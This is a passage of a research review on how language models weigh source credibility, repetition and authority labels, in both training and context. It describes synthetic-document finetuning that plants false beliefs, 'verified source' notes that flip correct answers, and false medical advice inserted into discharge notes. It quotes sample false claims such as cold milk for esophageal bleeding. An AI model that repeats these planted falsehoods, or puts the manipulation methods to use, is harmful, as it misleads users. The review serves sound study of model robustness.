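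The experiment measured only whether the model could repeat the more reliable outlet's description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether it would act as that outlet described, but their early results were inconclusive. Acting on a description is much harder for a model than repeating it, even without competing sources. In another experiment, they finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of chatbots that no other text contradicted, then asked it to respond as those chatbots would. With 300 identical copies of each description, it succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning. With paraphrases, it reached 17%. A model may therefore repeat a reliable source's claim without being able to act on it.

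### Web addresses as source labels

A web page's address identifies its source. Developers normally discard the address before pretraining, but several studies have tested the effect of keeping it.

The idea draws on an experiment in *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of knowledge the models stored per parameter. When each biography appeared 100 times, the models stored about one bit per parameter. They then added seven times as much "junk": biographies of 100 million other invented people, far too many for the models to learn about. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the models stored about 20 times less of what was in them.

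Junk data reduced the amount of knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what it meant, cut that reduction to a factor of 2. A model with 100 million parameters would store roughly 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. With 300 exposures and the token, junk no longer reduced the amount stored.

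Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and predict that real domain names would have the same benefit, but they did not test this in the experiment. The token marked biographies that would come up again, and the model learned more from them because remembering them helped it predict later text. The junk was no less accurate than the useful text, so the model did not have to choose between true and false claims. Nothing outside a biography's own repetitions mentioned the person, so the result shows that a label can help a model retain uncorroborated claims.

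In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's real domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as a standard model trained on 240 billion. The scores below are averages over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, from models that each trained on 160 billion tokens.

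| Label in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| A short description of the topic | 56.6 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |

Random strings worked as well as real names, even though a model can learn that a string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" stands for a respected site only from the text that follows it. The reputation attached to a name like Wikipedia's therefore had no measurable effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help by grouping pages that belong together. They suggest that the model may learn to give priority to the more useful groups, which would resemble trust, or may simply form a better organized picture of the web without ranking the groups.

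The size of the gain is also uncertain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce it with the same method, possibly because they used different data and tests. They did find a benefit when they mixed labeled and unlabeled pages throughout training. With full web addresses as labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. But the improvement appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples.

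In the same study, labelling pages with coarse ratings of their educational quality did not help. The follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that ratings about ten times finer sped up training, though combining them with web addresses brought no further gain. This again suggests that models benefit from detailed sorting and gain little from a plain statement that a page is good. In any case, these ratings measured how educational a page was, not how accurate.

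Faster learning does not show that a model believes a source. The tests in all three studies consist mostly of common knowledge and reasoning, on which good sources agree. None of the studies tested whether a model would absorb a false claim from a respected web address, so they provide no evidence about claims that other sources contradict or do not corroborate. One of the ten tests in the first study, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Adding domain names raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training a standard model on more data raised it to 37.8.

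A web address in the prompt can also influence a model after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of the trivia site Fact Monster before questions from a common-sense test, their model answered 60.9% correctly. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it answered 53.6% correctly. The model had clearly learned what kind of text goes with each address. But the experiment changed only the prompt, so it shows that an address can lead the same weights to produce better or worse answers, not whether the model had learned more from one site than the other.

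### Famous institutions make no difference

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of a source's apparent credibility. The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, a method for making a model absorb a chosen claim. They write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and a language model turns it into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all treat the claim as true. They then finetune the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Their standard run used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

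One of their 24 false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how deeply the model had absorbed it, they asked for things like the code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Finetuned models generally worked from the false claim, except when it was among the most absurd. They mostly kept to it even after being told that they had just been finetuned on something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns. Instructions in the prompt could also get a model to use a false claim, but the model abandoned it much more easily when challenged. In later work, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to take facts from the prompt more seriously, but they were still easier to argue out of those facts than models finetuned on 10,000 documents.

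Most of these claims conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining. One group was about events after the model's training data ended, such as an invented report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Nothing in pretraining contradicted these, but the model already treated many of them as plausible, so they are weaker evidence of how much effect the documents had.

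To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers rewrote the finished documents in several ways. One version attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed every person, affiliation and mark of authority. These three versions were equally effective. A fourth version, which replaced technical language with everyday language, did somewhat worse on some tests. That result is hard to interpret because the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the sharpest drop came in a test that used highly technical language.

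Other features of the documents had a clear effect:

- **Consistency and directness.** Starting from a batch of poor documents, the researchers revised one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the underlying description helped substantially, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making them look more realistic helped much less.
- **Quantity.** The researchers compared 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to absorb a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more.
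- **Variety.** More kinds of document made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but a large difference when they asked about its indirect consequences.
- **Plausibility.** The probability that the model gave to the false answer beforehand explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

These documents were not independent of one another, but their number was still decisive for the model, so a real lone claim would have to be repeated many times to have the same effect. A dictionary entry copied by a few websites falls far short of 2,000 documents, although a claim that doesn't conflict with what the model knows may need fewer.

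Even explicit warnings that a claim is false have little effect when models are finetuned on them. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on documents that described invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that the story was false. For a large Qwen model, the average share of answers that assumed such claims were true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Yet when the same documents were in the context, models recognized that the claims were false.

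According to the news article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents attributed the story to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as that Noah Lyles had won the race, worked better but still left the figure at 39.9%. Both the model's earlier knowledge and the documents themselves contradicted these claims.

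### Whether the results can be reconciled

Model size cannot explain the conflict. Random tags influenced larger models more, so the 70-billion-parameter model that Slocum and colleagues used should have responded to credible sources more strongly than the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

A better explanation is that only the random tags had predictive value during finetuning. In the first stage of the tag experiment, the model trained on about 2,000 definitions, and the tag always showed whether a definition would help it predict the answers. The synthetic documents used for finetuning gave no institution a record of being right or wrong. Any advantage for a famous name would have to come from pretraining, where the name appears in all kinds of text, including rumors and jokes about it. The tags also always appeared at the start of a short sentence, while a 500-token document may mention an institution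 anywhere.

*Negation Neglect* supports this explanation. Its models understood the warnings well enough to tell that a claim was false when they read them in context, but this understanding did not reduce what they learned from the source. It seems that a warning or a famous name affects learning only if it has helped the model predict other training text, and that knowing what it means is not enough.

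*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) finetuned Qwen models on multiple-choice questions with an annotation that pointed to one option, and varied how often that option was correct. The more reliable the annotation was in training, the more often the models chose the option it marked, possibly because following a reliable annotation is easier to learn than solving the questions. This shows that models learn to follow a predictive annotation when it appears in the context with the question, but does not test whether such an annotation makes them absorb a claim into their weights. The evidence also concerns contradicted claims, because a wrong annotation conflicts with the answer that the model might have worked out for itself. The wording of the annotation changed how closely the models followed it when answering, so its meaning still has some effect after training.

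The two experiments also made different comparisons. The clearest gap between tags was between a source that was always right and one that was always wrong. The synthetic documents cited a famous institution, an invented one or none, and an invented institution has no bad record. If models mainly learn to discount bad sources, as the result for the unseen tag suggests, all three versions of the documents should work equally well, and they did. The conspiracy website in the 2026 experiments is a problem for this account, since it did have a bad reputation. But the model could only have learned of that reputation in pretraining, and nothing in the finetuning data reinforced it.

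The number of documents may also have hidden a small effect. After training on 40,000 documents that agree, a model may absorb a plausible claim almost completely whatever the source, so a famous name could add little. The tag experiment used only one definition for each new alias, though, and the difference was still small. Repeating the comparison of institutions with 2,000 documents, near the point where models begin to absorb a claim, would be a fairer test. An even better test would first give some institutions a good record in the training data and others a bad one.

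This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly. It also implies that a model may treat the same source differently in training and in context. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave models conflicting documents and found that they preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, although repetition could reverse this preference. A famous name can thus make a model more likely to favor a claim in its context, even if the same name had no such effect in training.

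Text in ordinary pretraining usually comes without its web address, so the best way for a model to recognize a reference work may be by its style. Dictionary pages have a recognizable layout, with headwords, pronunciations and abbreviated parts of speech, and other texts use most of the words as the dictionary defines them. A model could therefore learn to absorb text in this layout more readily, much as models learned to favor definitions that began with "qwerty". No one has shown that this happens at the scale of real pretraining. If it does, the entry for dord would benefit from the layout as much as the correct entries around it, because the editors gave it a pronunciation and a part of speech too.

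## A trusted document against what the model already knows

When a document in the context contradicts what a model learned in training, the model usually gives the document's answer. How often it does so depends on the task, on how firmly the model has learned its own answer and, in most models, on how authoritative the source sounds. In nearly all the experiments, the document's claim contradicts what the model learned, because the experimenters asked questions with known answers and then supplied a wrong one.

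Early studies seemed to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. But when Xie and colleagues (2023) gave models a fluent passage written to support a wrong answer, they followed it about 96% of the time. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models follow a document less often when its claim is implausible or when they are confident in their own answer.

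### A single sentence is enough

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap between the first two studies to coherence. After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, which gives the model evidence against the new one.

The same paper tested five recent models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each question came after one false sentence, for example that David Nutter directed an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The false sentences had no author, publisher or date, so a claim did not have to come from a trusted source to override what these models had learned.

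The models followed the false sentence less often in another version of the test, where they first answered from memory and the next message said that a new source disagreed and gave the same sentence. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In this version, all five models kept their original answers more often when the subject's Wikipedia page had more visitors. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false claim on 84.6% of questions about the least popular third of subjects, but on only 53.8% of those about the most popular third. Page views are a rough measure of how often a subject appeared in a model's training data, so this fits the evidence that repeated exposure strengthens a claim in the weights.

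The instructions mattered even more. The models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to answer only from the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Much of the near-total agreement in the simplest version therefore probably came from models treating the prompt as a reading comprehension exercise. But some models kept following the sentence even when the instructions ruled that out.

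Some of the switching may have nothing to do with trust. Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that in more than 60% of cases, an unrelated passage placed before a question led models to disregard the answer they had learned.

### What the words "verified source" add

Measuring the effect of authority requires keeping the wrong answer fixed and changing only who endorses it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) did this with trivia questions and eight models. One version of each prompt had no source, and another added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. A flip was counted when a model answered correctly without the note but gave the wrong answer with it, so every flip replaced a correct answer the model could otherwise give.

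| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Wrong answers with it | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

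One sentence caused seven of the eight models to give up between 45% and 88% of their correct answers, while Gemini-3.1-Pro gave up almost none. The experimenters could score only about 77% of Gemini's responses, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Gemini's result shows that a capable model need not defer in this way.

In the five models with public weights, the experimenters also varied the wording of the note while keeping the same wrong answer. A hedged suggestion caused the fewest flips and the "verified source" caused the most, though two intermediate wordings did not always fall in order between them. The wrong answer alone therefore can't explain the whole effect. But a hedged suggestion also expresses less certainty than a verified one, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the source's status from the effect of how certain the note sounds.

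Most models responded much less to a user who claimed expertise than to the verified source. When the wrong answer came with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure", Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 79.6 for the verified source. GPT-OSS's rate rose by 20.8 points for the user and 79.3 for the source. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models. "Pretty sure" is again a weaker phrase than "verified", but a stricter version of the test attributed an identical claim to either a verified expert source or the user. The source still had the larger effect in all three models tested, by 20 to 50 points.

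Older models show a milder preference of the same kind. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. Each question came after a statement from a user, a document, both or neither, and each statement could be right or wrong. The researchers estimated how strongly the user, the document and the model's own knowledge each influenced the odds of a correct answer. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and test.

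This preference grows during the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the Llama family, the user's influence was 1.19 times the document's before that training and 0.85 times afterwards. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that the later training may favor authoritative sources, but they did not test which part of it was responsible.

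The label mattered less when the statement was more persuasive. When a statement simply gave the answer, the user's influence averaged about 0.85 times the document's. When GPT-4o tailored the statements to the details of each question, the ratio rose to between 0.97 and 0.99, and the models relied less on their own knowledge.

### Removing the response to authority

Kumar and Chopra also looked for the effect inside the five open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over many prompts with no source (μ₀), with a verified source endorsing the correct answer (μ_C), and with the same source endorsing the wrong answer (μ_W). They then calculated an "authority direction":

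v = (μ_C − μ₀) + (μ_W − μ₀), scaled to a length of 1

Because v averages over correct and wrong endorsements, it mostly captures the presence of an endorsement and not the error. To remove it, the researchers subtracted from the activations h the part that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

In Qwen3.5, this cut the share of trivia answers that followed the wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. The share fell less in OLMo-2 (from 82.8% to 53.3%), OLMo-3.1 (from 83.4% to 64.0%) and GPT-OSS (from 59.9% to 44.0%). It barely changed in Gemma-4, although that model was just as susceptible to the note.

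The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence that the direction helps cause the behavior. In the four models where removing the direction had worked, adding it to prompts that mentioned no source flipped between 16% and 59% of correct answers.

Deference to sources was also partly separate from agreement with users. The researchers fitted one direction to prompts with a wrong source and another to prompts with a wrong user. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11. Training a model to stop agreeing with mistaken users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a mistake from a document.

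It is less clear that removing the authority direction would make a model better. The study found no loss of accuracy on two general tests, but those tests were small enough to miss a loss of 6 to 14 points. It also did not check whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, and a model that ignored every endorsement would pass the test for resisting false ones.

### Students, professors and the World Health Organization

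If models respond to authority, a higher-ranking source should have a larger effect. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested this in *Who Endorsed It?* with 11 models and questions from algebra, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line saying which option a particular person thought was correct. In medicine, that person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's rank changed.

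Wrong endorsements generally lowered accuracy more when the endorser had a higher rank. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. A wrong endorsement from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. The model also became more confident when the physician misled it, concentrating more of its probability on one option.

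The same physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points when the endorsement was right. By a rough calculation, correct endorsements fixed about 83% of the model's errors, while wrong ones made the model abandon about 66% of its correct answers. The model therefore used its own knowledge only a little when deciding whether to follow the physician.

In many of these cases, the models knew little that the endorsement could contradict. Without an endorsement, the 11 models scored between 18% and 36% on the algebra questions, and random guessing among five options would score 20%. Copying a professor's answer is reasonable for a model that would otherwise be guessing. The experimenters took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, which probably gave the models no chance to work through the problem. This weakens the paper's conclusion that models trained to reason are no less susceptible,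 since they may not have been reasoning.

Not every study finds that credentials matter. Kumar and Chopra cite work by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which a stated level of expertise had little effect, but a claim had more effect in the first person than in the third.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied authority and evidence separately. They asked four models, among them GPT-4o and Grok-3, to rate 12 health claims on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each model then wrote a statement that opposed its own rating. The experimenters attributed this statement to an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a Johns Hopkins professor or the World Health Organization, and added evidence that ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomized trial. They measured the response as follows, with authority and evidence each scored from 1 to 4:

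trust elasticity = points moved toward the opposing statement / (authority × evidence)

The effect differed by type of claim. Some of the 12 claims were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. Others exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point in absolute terms. Trust elasticity was close to zero for the clearly false claims in every model, a result Qi and Lerman call immunity. It was generally higher for the other two types.

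The formula overstates the models' immunity because it divides the change in rating by authority. A two-point move for the World Health Organization and a randomized trial scores 2/16, or 0.125, while a one-point move for a Reddit user and a pilot study scores 1. Attributing the clearly false claims to the World Health Organization moved all four models' raw ratings one to two points toward agreement. That could take a model from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", so the model averages its earlier view with the source's claim without fully adopting the claim.

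The paper gives no good evidence that authoritative sources backfire, meaning that they push a model further from the view they promote. Its appendix does report backfire, and describes it as strongest for claims worded in absolute terms, where ratings fell as authority rose, by about three points in Llama. But the models had generally agreed with these claims at first, so a lower rating meant they had moved toward the opposing statement. A few averages were slightly negative, but the trust elasticities for the same claims are mostly positive, and the main text finds no consistent backfire.

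A source also did not always need authority to change a model's answer. On a claim about stretching before exercise, Llama moved the full six points of the scale in response to the Reddit user with the pilot study.

### False advice in hospital notes

The largest study of false claims in a trusted type of document is by Omar and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the design. Physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. The researchers also collected 140 examples of health misinformation from online forums and prepared simulated clinical cases containing false claims. They then asked 20 models to identify anything medically incorrect in this material.

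The models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of these basic prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

Acceptance rates varied widely between models. In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to any particular model, and newer and larger ones may do better. But larger models don't always do better, since Grok-4.20 often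 followed the verified source.

Physicians invented the false advice in the notes, while the posts contained rumors already in circulation. Because the claims differed, comparing the notes with the posts can't establish that models trust doctors and distrust Reddit. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, argues in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct, but the comparison can't establish that either. Science-Based Medicine incorrectly describes the models as having judged the same claims in both styles.

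Plausibility could account for much of the gap. Cold milk for a sore esophagus sounds harmless, whereas one of the forum rumors recommended rectal garlic. Popular myths are also often corrected in print, so a model has probably trained on many documents that reject them, but it may have trained on none that address a recommendation a physician has just made up. Some models may therefore have had no information for or against the false advice in the notes, and the basic prompts did not test their prior knowledge. The higher acceptance rate for the notes could reflect a lack of contrary knowledge as much as the influence of the hospital source.

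Two other results count against a simple preference for medical authority. Models rarely accepted the false claims in the simulated cases, although physicians had validated these clinical scenarios. Explicit appeals to authority also had little effect, raising overall acceptance from about 32% to 35%, far less than the 37-point difference between notes and posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes one such prompt, which began "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation as valid". However, in this prompt the user claims the authority, and Kumar and Chopra found that authority usually has less effect when it comes from the user. A discharge note also already implies that a clinician wrote it.

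Style and authority may also overlap inside the model. Mammen and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high school student, without naming either. Subtracting this direction made a model less susceptible to misleading endorsements from named experts. If a model represents expert prose and expert titles in similar ways, formal style alone could make a claim in the context more credible to it.

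The experiment with trivia questions shows that an authoritative label can matter when the claim stays the same. The medical study shows that models accept many false claims in a trusted type of document, but it doesn't show that they accept them because of the document type. To test that, researchers would have to put identical advice into a discharge note and a forum post, write each in both formal and casual language, and include both plausible and absurd recommendations.

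### When following the document is right

A model that follows a document over its own knowledge may be doing what the user wants. People attach documents because they want answers based on them, and a document may be more recent than the model's training, for example if a museum has since changed its closing time. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. The model should give that name if the user asks who holds the office according to the passage, but if the user asks who holds it today, that answer is wrong even though it is faithful to the passage.

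This objection is strongest against the experiments that put a false sentence before a question, because nothing told the models whether to treat the sentence as a premise. It is weaker against the results for models told to use their own knowledge. It hardly applies to the medical study, where the prompt asked the models to find errors, so accepting the false advice meant failing the task.

Changing a correct answer doesn't always show poor judgment either. If the source is as reliable as the respected reference in the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 50, a model that gave the document's answer a 5% chance should raise it to about 72% and switch. A model that gave it only a 1% chance should keep its own answer. The flip rates alone therefore don't show how many flips were unreasonable. However, a model has no track record for an unnamed "verified source", and a dishonest or careless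 writer can easily add the word "verified".

A test has to measure how a model responds to true claims as well as false ones. Li and colleagues recorded how often a model accepts a correct claim after giving a wrong answer on its own, and how often it keeps a correct answer when the source is wrong. On average, the 27 models they tested accepted 78% to 90% of the corrections but resisted only 31% to 41% of the wrong claims, depending on the test and on whether the claim came from a user or a document.

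Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives a score for how well a model tells correct claims from wrong ones. A model that follows every claim or ignores every claim scores 0, and one that follows every correct claim and no wrong ones scores 100. The table gives this score for two small models before and after Li and colleagues finetuned them on a mixture of correct, wrong and conflicting claims from users and documents.

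| Model | Corrections accepted | Wrong claims resisted | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 92% | 18% | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 65% | 67% | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 86% | 25% | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 65% | 59% | 24 |

The finetuned models' judgment improved, but they also rejected many more corrections, so measuring only resistance to wrong claims would overstate the improvement. A simpler method, instructing the model to rely on its own knowledge, raised another Qwen3 model's resistance from 45.3% to 56.5% without making it less likely to accept corrections.

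These scores still don't show whether a model judges the source or only its own certainty. A model could score well by deferring whenever it is unsure, regardless of the source. To help separate the two, Kumar and Chopra propose a follow-up that varies a claim's attribution while keeping the claim fixed, and separately varies whether the claim is correct. Huang would add passages that don't contain the answer, to catch models that respond to the mere presence of a document.

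The test should also show the model the source's record, such as 20 earlier claims of which 19 or only 10 proved right, and include both facts that change and facts that don't. A model that updates properly would accept a new closing time from the source with the good record, be more cautious about the other source, and reject a false date for a famous battle from either. A gullible model would accept every claim labeled "verified". The test should let the model report a disagreement by giving both answers and saying where each comes from. The medical study forced models to either accept or reject, and the other experiments usually made them pick one answer or rating. When several documents disagree, the model can use more than a label and its own memory.

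## One trusted source against several others

When documents in a model's context disagree about something its training didn't cover, the model has to choose between them using cues such as who published each one and how many agree. Most models favor official and institutional sources. But in the main study of the question, repeating a less trusted source's text once reversed this preference in all 13 models. Some newer models give copies less weight when the text includes where each report came from, but they don't do so reliably.

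### Invented people and invented newspapers

Schuster and colleagues used 373 fictional people, buildings, organizations and other subjects so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a building's capacity, to an equally plausible value. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, so the evidence concerns claims that another source contradicts. In one pair, the tables for a small business owner named Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is in October 1986 in one and August 1987 in the other.

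The sources are also invented, so a model can't rely on the reputation of a real newspaper. They include government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, named individuals, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 open models, which had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, had to pick one of the two values. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's output and calculated:

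preference for A's source = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources named)

Suppose a model gives October 1986 a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 75% when the registry is the source for that date and a social media user is the source for the other. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference the model already had for the date. Many models also favor whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

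Government sources ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When the researchers left out that phrase, most models still favored institutions, though less strongly. Naming an individual as the source then had mixed effects.

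The models also preferred more popular sources, favoring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. The preference for high-circulation newspapers disappeared when the researchers labeled the circulation figures as article IDs, so the models were not simply choosing the larger number. A source's academic title, age or gender had only a weak effect.

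### Stated and actual preferences

The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any conflicting tables. They compared these answers with the 13 models' choices between tables, using 15 contrasts such as old against young people for each model. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the actual one and was significantly stronger. In 38 cases it went the opposite way. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favored claims from younger people but rated older people as more credible. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to predict which claims it will accept.

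A careful reader would rather judge a source's credibility by how often it has been right than by its circulation or official status. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models the track records of two sources that made opposite claims. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same, so a reader who used the records would switch sides every time.

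GPT-6 Sol did exactly that, and its choices shifted by 100 percentage points. The shift was 73 points for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. When asked which source had the better record, all five models were right at least 98% of the time, so their choices differed because of how much they used the record.

The wording of the prompt can narrow this gap. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the shift from 1 point to about 26. Organizing those facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence brought the shift to 64 points. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family barely responded to the records under any of these prompts.

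A similar gap appears on tasks that aren't about sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that on logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposed answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

Declining to choose is often the best response to two equally plausible tables, especially if neither has a source. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without sources, eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59.4%, which fell to 45.8% when the tables had sources. A drop makes sense because a source gives some basis for choosing, but in Qwen2.5 14B the probability rose from 46.2% to 55.9%. Eleven models ranked the sources in the same order as before, so their ranking did not depend on being forced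 to choose.

### A majority and a repetition

Schuster and colleagues then set a claim from a government agency, the most preferred kind of source, against one from social media users, the least preferred. They gave the users' claim extra support in three ways.

| Support for the claim that contradicts the government | Times its table appears | Average change in preference | Answer the models favored |
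|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 2 | 33.9 points | The users' |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 1 | 6.2 points | The government's |
| One user, with the same table twice | 2 | 30.0 points | The user's |

A real majority of sources had little effect when its table appeared only once. Repeating the table reversed the preference for the government source, even though both copies came from the same user. Almost all of the majority's apparent effect therefore came from the repeated text, and adding a second user's name increased it by only about four points.

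Models also mostly chose repeated tables without a source over sourced tables that appeared only once. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither side had a source, so naming a source did reduce the effect somewhat. Telling the models to assess credibility and that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" also weakened it, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

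This test makes repetition unusually prominent because it repeats the whole table word for word. The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning that might have led them to notice the duplicate. Still, repeating a claim in the context strengthens it much as repetition in training does.

### When many poor sources should win

Siding with several weak sources against a strong one can be correct. By Bayes' rule, each independent source multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by its likelihood ratio. With two possible answers, a source that is right 95% of the time has a ratio of 95/5, or 19, and one that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5. The table shows how many independent weak sources it takes to outweigh one strong source when both answers start out equally likely.

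| Reliability of the good source | Weaker sources right 60% of the time | Right 70% | Right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 99% | 12 | 6 | 4 |

The numbers fall sharply when there are many ways to be wrong. Kawada and Kellis give a formula that implies the following ratio for a source that is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers:

likelihood ratio = r / (1 − r) × number of possible wrong answers

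With ten possible wrong answers, the 95% source has a ratio of 190 and each 60% source has a ratio of 15. Two 60% sources that agree have a combined ratio of 225, just enough to outweigh the 95% source. Unrelated people rarely make the same mistake by chance, so their agreement on an exact date of birth is strong evidence. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if both could have picked up a common mistake, such as a popular rumor.

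A model that sided with two independent users against a government registry could be right, but the models' answers to the three arrangements are inconsistent. Two users provide about the same evidence whether their names appear above one table or two, although a shared table may suggest that they worked together. One user who posts the same table twice provides no more evidence than one who posts it once, so no assumption about reliability would justify a 30-point change for the second copy.

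When a model's answer rests on a lone claim in a respected reference, one contradicting blog post should rarely change the answer, but several independent posts sometimes should.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

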